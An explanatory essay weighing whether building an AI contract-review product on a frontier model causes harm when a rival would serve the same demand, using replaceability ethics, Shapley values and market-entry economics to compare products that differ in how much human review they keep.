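# Same revenue, different product: comparing AI products by design when a rival would serve the same demand

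## The argument and the terms it uses

Many companies that sell AI products build them on another developer's frontier model, meaning one of the most capable general AI models at a given time, and pay that developer to use it. People who worry about the pace of AI development sometimes ask whether starting such a company does harm. A common answer is that it makes no difference, because a competitor would have served the same customers and paid the same developer. This overlooks differences between the products, since the competitor might have sold one in which the AI does more alone and people check less.

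### A contract-review assistant and its rival

Suppose a company is deciding whether to sell a contract-review assistant to law firms. A lawyer uploads a contract from the other side. The assistant compares it with the firm's standard terms and proposes changes, such as a lower cap on liability or a longer notice period. The lawyer accepts or rejects each change, and nothing goes back to the other side until she has been through them all.

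A rival is building on the same frontier model and trying to sell to the same law firms. Its product is an agent, an AI system that carries out a task through a series of actions, such as running commands, rather than only answering questions. The agent takes the contract from the inbox, edits it and sends it back, and no lawyer has to review it. If the company stays out of the market, the law firms will buy the agent.

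The case is invented, but real products come close to it. One that resembles the assistant comes from Mixus, a start-up whose chief executive, Elliot Katz, presented it in Stanford CodeX's *Email-Based AI Agents for Law Firms* (2026). Lawyers email it a document and it returns a redline (a copy showing the proposed edits), but software gates hold the output back until a person signs off. It runs on Claude, Anthropic's model family. Katz calls his products agents too, so a buyer can't tell from the word alone how much a person checks.

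Spellbook's Autonomous Contract Management has an intermediate level of autonomy. According to Keane (2026), in *Spellbook Builds on Its AI Foundation*, it collects contracts from email and chat and runs a first review before any lawyer opens them, but lawyers still negotiate. Two companies, ClawBank and Shodai, announced a case with more autonomy, in which AI agents negotiated, signed and executed a contract with no human intervention (iProfesional, *Por primera vez, agentes de IA negociaron y firmaron un contrato*, 2026).

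### Why the money worries people

Each time the assistant reads a contract, it sends the text to the frontier model, and the company pays for the processing. Part of what the law firms spend therefore goes to the model's developer. In *A business that scales with the value of intelligence*, Friar (2026), the chief financial officer of one such developer, OpenAI, described a cycle in which adoption brings revenue and "revenue funds the next wave of compute and innovation" (compute is the processing power that AI needs). Between 2023 and 2025, OpenAI's computing capacity grew from 0.2 to about 1.9 gigawatts and its annualized revenue from $2 billion to more than $20 billion. Eight months later, in *The Work Now Within Reach*, Friar (2026) made the same point about revenue and added that outside developers extend OpenAI's reach by building applications for needs OpenAI would not have spotted.

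A few applications have supplied a large part of a developer's income. Willison (2026), in *I think Anthropic and OpenAI have found product-market fit*, relays a press report from August 2025 that two coding products, Cursor and GitHub Copilot, accounted for $1.2 billion of Anthropic's revenue, then $4 billion. He thinks this kind of income matters less now that the developers sell agents directly to businesses. Revenue has also grown a great deal since then. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue*, reports that Anthropic earned that sum in the first half of 2026 alone, and that its five largest customers supplied about a quarter of its revenue over the first nine months of the year. A contract-review start-up would contribute very little to such totals. The worry is about the combined contribution of many such companies, so it applies to anyone deciding whether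 to start another.

The argument also rests on the view that faster AI development is dangerous, which not everyone shares. Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, discusses this concern in *Appendices to AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025). Any boost to an AI application might bring forward transformative AI (systems powerful enough to remake society) and so reduce the odds of handling it well. For applications on the edge of AI research, such as automated negotiation tools, Forethought says success could speed up development by adding to the hype and drawing in investment, but could also slow it down by drawing talented people away from other AI work. It expects the net effect to be very small. Forethought does not list payments for model use, unless they count as investment.

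The worry takes another form when the application itself helps researchers. In a thread collected in *All of stuhlmueller's Comments + Replies*, a reader asked the makers of Elicit, an AI research assistant, whether their product would speed up work on more capable AI. Contract review is a simpler case because it has no such direct use in AI research, so the worry is almost entirely about the money.

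### The usual reply

The reply depends on the counterfactual, which here means what would have happened if the company had not entered the market. Replaceable revenue is revenue that a rival would have earned from the same customers if this product had not existed. Suppose the assistant would earn $10 million a year, and the company would pay $3 million of that to the model's developer. If a rival would otherwise have earned $9.5 million from the same law firms, that $9.5 million is replaceable and only $500,000 is new. If the rival would also have paid the developer 30% of its revenue, the company's decision makes the developer $150,000 a year richer, a twentieth of the $3 million.

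The equal 30% is a simplification that could be wrong in either direction. An agent that works through a contract on its own may call the model far more often than an assistant that stops and waits for a lawyer. Willison observes that coding agents use vastly more tokens, the fragments of text that developers bill for, than earlier chat tools did. If contract agents behave the same way, the rival would have paid the developer more than the company does.

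The rival could even be a frontier developer. Brookings' *What happens when AI companies compete with their customers* describes how Anthropic has moved into application markets where it competes with companies like Thomson Reuters and with its own business customers. If Anthropic would otherwise have sold the law firms their contract tool, it would have kept the whole subscription. When a start-up running on Claude wins those customers, Anthropic gets only the fee for model use. Other large companies have also entered this market. Microsoft launched its legal product in October 2026, becoming the fourth AI giant in five months to build one, according to Ambrogi's *Microsoft Launches Copilot for Legal* (2026).

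Forethought reasons in a similar way about markets in general. Where the financial prizes are large, it argues, discouraging one developer achieves little because others may step in. It applies the same logic to good works: someone who invests in a useful application may only displace equivalent work that the market would have paid for anyway. So the reply has a cost for the company that relies on it. It removes the blame for speeding up AI, and it removes the credit for the product as well. (Ethicists discuss the moral side of this as the problem of replaceability.)

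### Five premises and a conclusion

In the contract case, though, the rival would not have sold the same thing. The law firms would have spent about the same amount, and their contracts would have gone out with no lawyer reading them. An argument that the company's decision matters after all can start from there:

1. A rival would capture nearly all of the same demand.
2. The rival's product would have less human review.
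3. The human review in the company's product is effective.
4. The difference between the two products lasts long enough to matter.
5. Products shape usage norms beyond their own customers.

Conclusion: by entering the market, the company can change how people use AI even though total revenue stays the same.

Premise 1 establishes that the revenue is replaceable and determines what the assistant displaces. If the law firms would otherwise have bought the agent, the assistant has a lawyer look at contracts that no lawyer would have read. If they would otherwise have bought nothing, a lawyer would have read the whole contract and drafted every change herself, so the assistant may well reduce human attention. It would also bring the developer new revenue.

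In premise 2, human review means any step at which a person can look at what the AI has done or is about to do, and can change or stop it. The design difference between two products is how they differ in what the AI does alone and what a person checks. Much of that difference can come from defaults, the settings a user gets without choosing them. For example, the rival's agent might well include an option to hold every contract for approval, but if that option is off by default and few law firms turn it on, premise 2 can still be true.

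Premise 3 is meant to exclude cases where a product asks for approval but nobody examines anything. Review is nominal when the product asks a person to approve something, whether or not the person looks, and effective when it stops harmful or mistaken actions. At the Stanford CodeX meeting, an attendee asked Katz what would slow down overworked people who rubber-stamp things. Katz answered that a named person is on record as responsible for each check, which puts the same pressure on a reviewer as a law firm already puts on a junior lawyer. If that pressure fails and the lawyer in the invented case clicks through forty changes in a minute, the two products will look different on the screen but send out much the same contracts.

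Premise 4 concerns time. The rival might add a review step within months because law firms ask for one, or the company might drop its own because customers find it slow and are leaving for the agent. In either case the products converge, meaning that they come to share a design. A feature counts as irreplaceable design if customers would not have got it from the rival, or would have got it only later. If they would have got it later, the company's contribution is to provide it sooner, and six weeks sooner is worth much less than five years sooner.

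The conclusion is only that the use of AI changes, and a change need not be an improvement. Lawyers are expensive, and a client who pays for an hour of checking that finds only a trivial error is worse off. To say that the company does good, one must add that preventing the mistakes its review catches is worth more than the review costs.

### Direct and wider effects

Premises 1 to 4 are enough to establish a direct effect on the people whose contracts the assistant handles: the lawyers, their clients and the parties on the other side. This effect is limited because the assistant, however good its review, cannot catch mistakes in contracts it never handles.

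The wider effect also depends on premise 5. A usage norm is what users, buyers and builders commonly do with AI and expect of others, for instance whether someone reads the output before anyone relies on it. A lawyer used to checking each change may move to another firm and ask for the same there. A corporate client may start to require sign-off from every outside lawyer it hires, and another start-up may copy the review screen. Friar describes habits spreading like this when she writes that people bring their familiarity with ChatGPT from home to work, and that experience at work can change what they expect from AI in their personal lives.

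A product's influence on norms has no ceiling of the same kind, since a norm can reach people who have never heard of the company and can outlast the company itself. If the agent sells well, sending out contracts that nobody has read may become ordinary practice, even at law firms that never bought the agent. This influence is also much harder to observe or to attribute to any one product, and the rival can affect norms in the same way.

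### The idea behind the argument

The argument adapts the older idea of differential development, which means speeding up helpful technologies relative to harmful ones. Effective Altruism Concepts' *Differential progress* attributes the idea to a 2002 paper by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who recommended slowing harmful technologies and hastening those that would reduce the harm. Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues, in *Differential technology development preprint on the concept*, credit Bostrom's later book *Superintelligence* and explore when people could put the idea into practice. The instinct may be much older. Sandberg, in *Differential Technology Development*, points to the school of Mo Zi in China's Warring States era, which spread knowledge of defensive warfare to make attack impractical.

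Forethought's *AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025) applies the idea to AI products. It accepts that the market will produce most valuable applications soon after they become possible, and that a determined builder may speed up the most obviously profitable ones by only weeks or months. But Forethought thinks AI changes quickly enough that a small lead could still determine whether a protective tool arrives before the danger it protects against.

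The contract case does not fit this scheme neatly. Forethought mostly has in mind whole applications that could arrive sooner, such as forecasting tools or systems for verifying treaties. AI contract review arrives at about the same time whether or not the company enters, but the company can influence its form. Forethought's idea of differential paradigm development is a closer match. It means helping safer-looking ways of building AI to succeed, including ways of structuring key applications. One of its examples is favoring agents that engineers assemble around a language model over agents trained end to end, because people can see more of how an assembled agent works.

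The case for trying rests on path dependence, meaning that what people build in the future depends on the foundations available to them. Forethought also gives two reasons for doubt. Some paradigms may win whatever anyone does, and the dominant ones often come from wealthy companies, which makes backing an alternative very expensive. Both reasons apply to a small company hoping that its review screen will catch on across the legal market.

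## Whether it matters that someone else would build it

Most of the careful writing on "someone else would do it anyway" is about whether a person does any good or harm by taking a job that another applicant would have filled. The reasoning also applies, with some changes, to a company deciding whether to enter a market that a rival would otherwise serve.

### Same job, different conduct

MacAskill (2013), in *Replaceability, Career Choice, and Making a Difference*, imagines Sophie, a graduate who could work as a doctor for a charity in the developing world. In his example, she would save ten lives a week there. Charity jobs are competitive, so the charity would otherwise have hired someone slightly less good, who might have saved nine. The difference Sophie makes is therefore one life a week, not the ten we would naturally credit her with.

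Sophie's other option is a lucrative job, from which she would give away two thirds of her salary. If she turned it down, someone else would do the job for the same salary, but people in such jobs usually donate very little. So most of her donations would not happen without her, even though she is replaceable as an employee.

An analysis based only on revenue misses this second case. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the rival's agent would send out 30 contracts in every thousand with a serious mistake, and the company's assistant sends out 20. Someone who looked only at the assistant would count 20 mistakes against the company, while someone who looked only at revenue would count none, because the law firms spend the same either way. By MacAskill's method, the company prevents ten mistakes per thousand contracts, and would cause ten if the figures were reversed.

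The size of the gap depends on how much freedom the person in the job has. 80,000 Hours, a career-advice organisation of which MacAskill was president, discussed this for bankers in an early article, *The replaceability effect*. It argued that an ethical banker will do better than her replacement whenever she faces a choice she is fairly free to make, and that if she never faces one, her being the banker does no harm anyway. A founder has more of these choices than a junior banker, since she decides what the product does by default, though her investors and customers can push back.

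### Harm and integrity

MacAskill also asks whether Sophie may take a job that harms people, and his answer has conditions that matter for a company. His first example is an engineering job at a petrochemical company. Someone else would take it if she didn't, so she makes people worse off only if the company emits more carbon dioxide with her than with her replacement. She cares about the harm, and he supposes the typical petroleum engineer does not, so the company may well emit less with her. Because each ton of carbon dioxide harms everyone in the world slightly, a lower total leaves nobody worse off.

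The assistant might lead to ten fewer mistakes per thousand contracts than the agent, yet still let through some that the agent would not have made. For instance, a tired lawyer might reject a change her client needed. That client is worse off because the company entered the market.

MacAskill's second example is a closer match. A trader's speculation on wheat hurts poor people, but not the same poor people her replacement would have hurt. He compares her to someone who diverts a runaway train from five people towards one. If the harm is an unintended side effect and she does less of it than her replacement would, he thinks taking the job can be the better choice, even if it pays no more than a harmless one. The design argument depends on this last point, since the company is not proposing to give its profits away. If she would do at least as much harm as her replacement, MacAskill says she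 needs a far larger benefit to offset it. So would a company whose product turns out to be no more careful than its rival's.

His real-life case is Oskar Schindler, who ran munitions factories for the Nazis, used the money to save 1,200 Jews, and deliberately ran the factories less efficiently than his replacement would have. The case illustrates well how someone can take a role that another person would have filled and act differently in it. But it is a poor guide to business, because Schindler wanted his product to be worse for the customer, and a software company that tries this will lose its customers to the rival.

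The integrity objection comes from the philosopher Bernard Williams. In his example, George opposes chemical weapons but is offered a job making them. If he refuses, someone far more zealous will take the job and get more weapons made. Williams thinks George's convictions still give him a strong reason to refuse. MacAskill grants this for George but says that many people have no such convictions about the job, or have convictions that rest on a mistake. A campaigner who won't work for an oil company because she wants to protect the climate should think again if working there would protect it better. Friedrich Engels hated his job at a capitalist firm but kept it to pay for Marx's research.

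This is a fair reply to a founder who dislikes AI companies because of the damage they do. It doesn't answer a founder who thinks it is wrong in itself for a machine to negotiate on someone's behalf, because her objection doesn't depend on the consequences.

### How much would have happened anyway

80,000 Hours published a correction in 2015, *‘Replaceability’ isn’t as important as you might think (or we’ve suggested)*. It admitted that in its early days it had sometimes suggested that a person's direct impact in a job is typically near zero, and had used this as a partial defence of taking harmful jobs. It apologised, partly because it feared it had put people off working for good organisations, including 80,000 Hours itself.

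The correction's main point is that replaceability shows that a person's true impact is less than it looks, but not how much less. If half the harm in a job would have happened anyway, the other half is still a lot of harm. The employer may find nobody else at the same salary, or the next candidate may be much worse. The person who would have had the job also does something else instead, which has its own effects. 80,000 Hours now recommends researching the particular case, such as by asking an employer what it would do if it couldn't hire you.

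Kuhn explains in *Replaceability arguments are overblown* that replacement is often partial because some firms don't have a fixed number of posts. He says the trading firm Jane Street, for example, hires everyone good enough who comes along. If one of its employees had never joined, the firm would have had one fewer employee instead of hiring someone else.

Even at ordinary firms, Kuhn argues, one more applicant changes the total. He uses the textbook model of supply and demand, where elasticity measures how strongly people or firms respond to a change in pay. If *e<sub>s</sub>* is the elasticity of supply (applicants) and *e<sub>d</sub>* that of demand (employers), the applicants' side captures this share of the gains when someone joins the market:

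*e<sub>d</sub>* / (*e<sub>s</sub>* + *e<sub>d</sub>*)

In the same model, this fraction is also the number of extra jobs that result from one extra applicant. It is one half when the two elasticities are equal. When employers will hire any number of people at the going wage, *e<sub>d</sub>* is infinite and the fraction is one, which is the Jane Street case. The fraction is zero, meaning full replacement, only if employers never change the number of posts.

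Two readers qualified this in the comments under Kuhn's essay. Benjamin Todd of 80,000 Hours estimated that each extra worker adds 0.2 to 0.8 jobs in ordinary job markets, depending on the market. Paul doubted that the number ever reaches one. He argued that a firm may hire everyone above a certain standard, but the standard will gradually rise as more good people enter the trade, which offsets some of each newcomer's effect.

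The software equivalent of Jane Street is a law firm that buys every tool that saves more than it costs. Such a firm would buy both the assistant and the agent, so the assistant would displace nothing. If Todd's range held for contract software, though there is no particular reason it should, between $2 million and $8 million of the company's $10 million annual revenue would be new. At a 30% fee, the model's developer would gain $600,000 to $2.4 million, compared with $150,000 when the rival would have earned $9.5 million. Partial replacement therefore weakens the company's case in two ways. It brings back part of the worry about money, and it shrinks the diversion share, the fraction of the product's use that would otherwise have gone to the rival and to which the gap in design applies.

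### Complicity

Someone may accept the arithmetic but object that doing slightly less harm than a rival would is still doing harm. The Oxford Uehiro Centre's *If you want to do the most good*, a post on its practical ethics blog, complains that the replaceability argument has no moral limit. Any drug dealer can say that another dealer would take his corner and be more violent. Pablo Escobar built houses, schools and health centers and probably thought of himself as a national hero. MacAskill does exclude what he calls reprehensible careers, such as hit man or child trafficker, because decent people couldn't bring themselves to do such work and because it would give philanthropy a bad name. The post replies that these practical reasons don't separate the drug dealer from the banker.

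The philosopher Richard Yetter Chappell proposed a distinction in the comments. A hit man violates someone's rights directly and deliberately, and he isn't excused because someone else would have taken the job. A banker who keeps within the law may cause harm indirectly, through a system with many participants, so it is reasonable to ask what would have happened without him. The post's author was only partly persuaded, and argued that ten hit men would all have a reprehensible job even if each gave the victim a dose of poison too small to kill on its own.

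Selling a contract tool falls on the banker's side of Chappell's line because law firms choose the tool, a lawyer approves its changes, and its mistakes are accidents. The payments to the model's developer are harder to classify. *Several promising software engineers have asked me*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, advises against ever working at a frontier AI company because its author expects that research to hasten human extinction. For someone who believes this, each payment looks much like one of the ten doses.

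A company that pays a developer who would have been paid anyway may say that it contributes nothing. Katz (not the Katz who heads Mixus) rejects this argument for consumers. He argues that a purchase can causally contribute to a wrong even when so many other people are buying that the purchase doesn't change the outcome.

In *Complicity and causality*, the legal philosopher John Gardner examines when an arms dealer can excuse his sales by saying that somebody else would have made them. Even if the total number of weapons sold would be the same without him, the dealer has to justify his own sales. He may point to the sales he prevented only if he sells arms *in order to* prevent them, and plainly he doesn't. He can't justify his sales afterwards by subtracting the ones a rival would have made.

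This condition is strict, but a founder can meet it. The arms dealer fails it because displacing other dealers played no part in his decision. A founder who enters the market to keep unread contracts from going out has the right kind of reason, provided it guides what she does. One test is what she would do if the rival added the same review step tomorrow. If she would carry on as before, she was using the rival as an excuse. She might have other good reasons to carry on, such as a useful product and forty employees, but then she should defend the company on those grounds.

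A gap between two products also doesn't show that building one of them is the best use of anyone's time. *Several promising software engineers* makes this point about engineers who say "better me than the alternative". Their argument assumes that they won't be better than their replacements at making AI more powerful, that they will be better at making it safe, and that they could do nothing more useful outside the company. The author would not want humanity's future to depend on the first assumption, "my not being too good at my job". The author also doubts that the engineers would be better at making AI safe, and rejects the claim that they could do nothing more useful elsewhere, because the author thinks policy work is more promising.

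If a founder builds an assistant so good that law firms spend more on AI than they would have spent on the agent, the extra spending would not have happened without the founder's product.

### Choosing the rival

The comparison depends on which rival the founder picks, and she can always imagine one with worse products and fewer scruples.

Experiments give some reason to worry about this. In *Morals in Multi-Unit Markets*, by Ziegler, Romagnoli and Offerman, people traded for small sums of money, and each trade cancelled a donation to UNICEF for measles vaccines. In two versions of the market, a trader who held back could reduce the number of trades. In a third, any trader could serve the whole market alone, so holding back achieved nothing. In that third market, 83% of participants tried to make trades that earned them almost nothing and did comparatively large harm, against 16% and 32%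 in the other two.

Participants rated trading about equally inappropriate in all three markets, but in the third they stopped acting on that view. Ziegler and colleagues also gave some traders selected information from earlier sessions to make them expect more people to trade, and those traders then traded more themselves.

In the third market the replacements were real, so the excuse was at least accurate. A founder is partly guessing that a rival would build the product, which leaves more room for wishful thinking. Danzer and Holzmann found in a study of consumers that having the excuse available changes people's beliefs about how common selfish behaviour is and makes it feel less wrong to them. People may use the excuse less where there is a clear social norm against the behaviour, which is consistent with the experiments in *The limits to moral erosion in markets* (Bartling and Özdemir,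 2023).

The best evidence that a rival is real is a product that law firms can already buy. Its maker has already decided whether a person must review contracts, so the founder doesn't have to guess. She can install the product, leave every setting alone, and see whether it sends out a contract without review.

A published roadmap is weaker evidence, because companies have reasons to promise more autonomy than they deliver. The contract that AI agents negotiated and signed for ClawBank and Shodai proves that agents can do this, but not that a hundred law firms were about to buy a product that does it. A funded team with engineers and a sales force shows that someone could serve these customers soon, but gives little indication of what the team will build. The founder can also ask the law firms which product was their second choice, much as 80,000 Hours suggests asking an employer about the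 second candidate.

Often the honest answer will be a spread of possible rivals. Suppose the founder gives a 50% chance to the agent, with its 30 mistakes per thousand contracts, a 30% chance to a product much like her own, with 20, and a 20% chance to a more cautious one, with 10. The expected number of mistakes without her is

0.5 × 30 + 0.3 × 20 + 0.2 × 10 = 23.

Her own product makes 20 mistakes per thousand, so she prevents three per thousand. If she had compared it only with the worst rival, she would have estimated ten, more than three times her actual effect.

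Kuhn would probably say that even this is too precise. He thinks hiring decisions are so opaque that it is nearly impossible to work out what would have happened otherwise, and software purchases can't be much clearer. Paul's answer seems right here too. Not knowing is a reason to distrust the obvious model, but not to assume that there would have been no replacement. A founder who can't name her rival should consider a wider range of possibilities instead of assuming whichever rival suits her.

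### Two founders who enter because of each other

Even a sincere founder with a real rival can go wrong if the rival is reasoning in the same way. Suppose Ana and Ben are each thinking of selling contract software to the same law firms. Each thinks any such product does some harm, because contracts go unread or money goes to the model's developer, so both would prefer that nobody sold one. Each also believes the other would build the more reckless product. The table gives the harm each founder expects, in invented units.

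| | Ben stays out | Ben enters |
|---|---|---|
| **Ana stays out** | Ana expects 0, Ben expects 0 | Ana expects 4, Ben expects 2 |
| **Ana enters** | Ana expects 2, Ben expects 4 | Ana expects 3, Ben expects 3 |

If Ana thinks Ben will enter, she should enter too, because the harm is 3 if they share the market and 4 if he has it to himself. If she thinks he will stay out, she should also stay out, because the harm is 0 if neither enters and 2 if she enters alone. The same reasoning applies to Ben. So if each expects the other to enter, both enter, and each believes they have reduced the harm from 4 to 3.

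Ana and Ben are both mistaken about what would have happened. Ana entered the market because she thought Ben would serve it without her, but he entered only because he expected her to enter. If he had known she was staying out, he would have stayed out too, and the law firms would have had neither product. The founders also can't both be right about the designs. If both products are as careful as their makers think, together they add two units of harm, although each founder claims to have prevented one.

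The same thing happens to the money. Suppose the law firms spend $10 million a year, whether they buy from one company or both, and $3 million of it goes to the developer. Ana says her entry added nothing to the developer's revenue, because Ben would have brought in the $3 million without her. Ben says the same about Ana. By their reasoning, neither of them contributed to the developer's revenue, even though the developer receives $3 million a year from their sales.

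*Shapley values* (Sempere, 2019) collects puzzles of this kind. Newton and Leibniz invented calculus at roughly the same time, so by the usual counterfactual measure neither had any impact. If ten people each release a copy of a dangerous AI model, and the first copy is enough to do the damage, each can say that the other nine would have done it anyway. Sempere proposes using the Shapley value, a measure from game theory that averages what each person adds over every order in which the people might have arrived. If Ana arrives first, she adds $3 million and Ben adds nothing. If Ben arrives first, the reverse is true. Each is therefore credited with $1.5 million, and the shares add up to the actual total of $3 million.

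Sempere recommends using the Shapley value for decisions as well as for assigning credit and blame. That can go wrong when the other party has already acted. If Ben's product is installed at every law firm and he isn't leaving, Ana's entry adds nothing to the developer's income, and a rule that holds her responsible for $1.5 million could keep her from improving on what he sells. The Shapley value is a good way to divide responsibility afterwards. For deciding what to do, it matters more whether Ben has already committed himself, for example by shipping a product, or is still waiting to see what Ana does.

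80,000 Hours offered an answer to the symmetry problem in the second article of its early series, *Collective Action*. It argued that the problem is convincing only if everyone chooses at the same moment without talking to each other. In reality, graduates enter a harmful industry over several years and can see how many others already have. An organisation could keep count and tell people when enough have entered.

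In the table above, talking would be enough. Once Ana and Ben each know that the other would rather stay out, neither has a reason to break a promise to do so. But founders also like money. Suppose having the market to herself is worth as much to Ana as avoiding 3 units of harm, and half the market is worth 1.5. She now does better by entering whatever Ben does. If he stays out, for example, entering gives her a net harm of 2 − 3 = −1, which is better than the 0 she gets by staying out. If the same is true of Ben, both enter, and each ends up with a net harm of 3 − 1.5 = 1.5, which is worse than if neither had entered. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and a promise alone won't fix it. The graduates' solution is also not much use to founders because they keep their plans secret, and competitors who agree to stay out of a market may be breaking competition law.

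Symmetry can also do damage after both have entered. If Ana's standard is to be no worse than Ben, she can drop a review step when he does, and then he can drop another. GovAI's *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, a brief on the policies of AI companies, warns that judging risk this way could erode safety standards. The erosion could be sudden, with one defector leading many others to lower their protections at once, or so gradual that nobody notices. A founder who justifies entering by comparison with a rival therefore also needs a minimum level of review that doesn't depend on the rival's.

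### How the whole field readjusts

All these comparisons remove one company and hold most other things fixed. Another approach is to let everyone respond and compare the outcomes once things have settled. In principle, a complete counterfactual would include those responses, but in practice people tend to consider only the nearest rival's.

Todd (2012), in a thesis on career choice, called the narrow method the Simple Analysis. His Sophisticated Analysis follows the chain in which the person who didn't get the job takes another one, which displaces someone else, and so on. Companies set off such chains too. If the assistant wins the law firms' business, the rival still has its engineers, its investors and a working agent. It may sell the agent to insurers or property managers, and the agent would then send out unread contracts for them. Those sales don't change the comparison if the rival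 would have made them anyway, but if losing the law firms makes it sell to these customers sooner, part of the harm has only moved to them.

The effect of displacing someone can depend heavily on what they do next. In one of Sempere's examples, the Against Malaria Foundation spends $1 million on bed nets, and the British aid department would otherwise have spent $500,000 on the same nets. If the department has no other use for its money, the charity's true contribution is $500,000. If the department spends it on something half as valuable as nets, the contribution rises to $750,000. A displaced AI company could just as easily do something harmful next, which would lower the contribution of whoever displaced it.

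Customers and companies also readjust how much they spend on safety. Suppose AI companies spend money on safety until another dollar there helps their business no more than a dollar spent on making the product more capable. Any safety feature that customers would pay for will then appear eventually, and a company changes little by supplying it first. By this reasoning, a company makes the most difference with the features that are hardest to sell. A record of every edit will probably appear anyway, since law firms will want one for their own protection. But many customers will be annoyed by a rule that a lawyer must open each change before she can accept it, so the market may never supply one.

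People demand more safety after they see something go wrong, and relax when nothing does. If the agent had won the market, news of one badly botched contract might have led every large law firm to insist on a lawyer's approval. The assistant may delay that reaction by preventing the botched contract, which is a reason to expect a smaller long-run effect than ten fewer mistakes per thousand. It is a weak reason to want the mistakes, since clients would certainly suffer from them and the reaction might be late or excessive, or might never come.

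Nobody can trace all these responses for a particular start-up. Paul's advice about job markets was to stop reasoning through the details and think in terms of elasticities, and a similar approach works here. The founder can estimate the direct gap and the fraction of it that the rest of the field will undo. If the gap is ten mistakes per thousand and the field undoes 40% of it, six remain. Someone who thinks full automation is inevitable will put the fraction near 100% in the long run and count only the mistakes the assistant prevents before then.

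## When two different products compete for the same demand

Premise 1 is that a rival would capture nearly all of the same demand, and premise 2 is that the rival's product would have less human review. It is hard for both to be true, because the more the two products differ, the fewer customers they are likely to share. A law firm that insists on a lawyer approving every change may not want the agent at any price, and one that wants contracts handled without its lawyers may have no use for the assistant. Each assistant customer who would never have bought the agent brings the model's developer new revenue.

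### Business stealing

Economists call it business stealing when an entrant takes sales from its rivals instead of attracting new buyers. Mankiw and Whinston (1986), in *Free entry and social inefficiency*, worked out when this makes entry wasteful. In their model, each firm pays a set-up cost to enter a market and then sells at a price above the cost of making one more unit. They compare the number of firms that choose to enter with the number that would be best for buyers and sellers together.

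If all the products are identical, too many firms tend to enter. An entrant spends money setting up and counts every sale as a gain, although some of those sales are only taken from other sellers. In one example, seven firms enter a market where three would be best. In another, the firms act as a cartel and total sales stay the same however many enter, so every firm after the first adds only its set-up cost.

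Different products can reverse this result. When buyers value variety, a new product may be worth more to them than they pay for it, and the entrant can't collect the difference. One more firm then changes the total benefit by

entrant's profit − margin on the sales that existing firms lose + value of the added variety beyond what buyers pay.

Suppose the assistant makes a profit of $1 million after set-up costs, and takes sales on which the rival would have made $1.5 million. If the products were identical, its entry would leave buyers and sellers together $500,000 worse off. If having the choice is worth an extra $800,000 to the law firms, buyers and sellers together are $300,000 better off. Mankiw and Whinston show that either the rival's loss or the benefit of choice can be larger, depending on what buyers want and how the sellers compete.

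Mankiw and Whinston count sales taken from a rival against the entrant, while someone who accepts the design argument counts them in its favor. In the contract case, those sales mean that a lawyer reads contracts no lawyer would otherwise have had to read. New sales can be a benefit in Mankiw and Whinston's model, but they worry a person who wants less money to reach AI developers. The model's total surplus also leaves out anyone who neither buys nor sells the product, such as the other party to a contract.

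### The diversion share

The diversion share, *d*, ranges from 0, when all of the assistant's use is new, to 1, when all of it would otherwise have gone to the agent.

Economists measure something very similar, called a diversion ratio. One version is the fraction of a product's buyers who would choose a particular alternative if the product disappeared. *Demand Estimation with Text and Image Data* (2025) calculates this from an experiment in which people gave their first and second choices of book. Of the people who chose a given book first, it takes the fraction who chose a particular other book second. A founder could ask law firms for their first and second choices too.

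Another version, which appears in *Demand estimation without outside good shares* (2026), covers only the buyers who switch after a very small price rise. These buyers were the closest to leaving, and their second choice may not be typical. A company deciding whether to enter needs the first version, because staying out removes its product for everyone.

Strictly, *d* should count contracts rather than law firms, since a firm might buy both products and use the agent only for routine confidentiality agreements. But business customers of AI models seem to do most of their work with one model. *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) found that about half the firms buying models through Microsoft's cloud used more than one in a month, but most of those gave over 90% of their use to a single model. If law firms behave the same way, counting firms is close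 enough.

### One hundred law firms

Suppose 100 law firms each send out 1,000 contracts a year. A firm that wants either product will pay $100,000 a year for it. The table shows what the firms buy with and without the company in the market. All the numbers are invented.

| What the firm is willing to buy | Firms | Without the company | With the company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Either product | 50 | 50 buy the agent | 30 buy the assistant, 20 buy the agent |
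| Only the assistant | 20 | 20 buy nothing | 20 buy the assistant |
| Only the agent | 20 | 20 buy the agent | 20 buy the agent |
| Neither | 10 | 10 buy nothing | 10 buy nothing |

Without the company, the agent has 70 customers and earns $7 million. With it, the assistant has 50 customers and the agent 40, and together they earn $9 million. Thirty of the assistant's customers would otherwise have bought the agent, so *d* is 30/50, or 0.6. The other 20 are new and account for the whole $2 million increase. If each company pays the model's developer 30% of its revenue, the developer's income rises from $2.1 million to $2.7 million.

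The 20 new customers bought the assistant because it is cautious. Perhaps their insurers or clients require a lawyer to approve every change, which ruled out the agent. The feature that makes the assistant better than its rival therefore also widens the market for AI. Using the assistant may later make some of these firms comfortable enough to switch to the agent.

Many businesses could still make that first purchase. Bonney, Breaux and colleagues (2026), in *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, used a US Census Bureau survey to estimate that 18% of American firms used AI in at least one business function between November 2025 and January 2026. Large law firms are well ahead. According to Move the Needle's *Legora raises $550m to put AI agents to work in law firms* (2026), more than half of the 50 highest-grossing US law firms are customers of Legora, a single legal AI company. A contract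 start-up is more likely to find first-time buyers among smaller firms.

New customers also need a different comparison for mistakes, because lawyers used to do all their work. The agent makes 30 serious mistakes per thousand contracts and the assistant makes 20, so the 30 firms that would have used the agent avoid a total of 300 mistakes a year. If the lawyers at the 20 new firms made 15 per thousand, the assistant adds 100 mistakes a year and the net reduction falls to 200. If they made 25, the assistant prevents another 100, for a total of 400.

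The share of a product's customers taken from a rival can differ from the share of its revenue taken from that rival. *Merger Analysis with Unobserved Prices* (2024) makes this distinction for diversion ratios. If the agent cost $150,000 a year, the rival would lose $4.5 million from those 30 firms while the assistant earned $5 million. Then 90% of the assistant's revenue would be replaceable, although *d* would still be 0.6. If the agent cost about $167,000, the company's entry would add nothing to total revenue, even though two in five of its customers had never bought such a product.

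### How different the products can be

In the next table, prices are equal again and the gap between the designs varies. The assumptions are that fewer firms find both products acceptable as the gap widens, and that the assistant always wins 60% of the firms that do. Ten firms still buy nothing.

| | Nearly alike | Moderately different | Very different |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firms willing to buy either product | 90 | 50 | 10 |
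| Firms willing to buy only the assistant | 0 | 20 | 40 |
| Firms willing to buy only the agent | 0 | 20 | 40 |
| Diversion share *d* | 1 | 0.6 | 0.13 |
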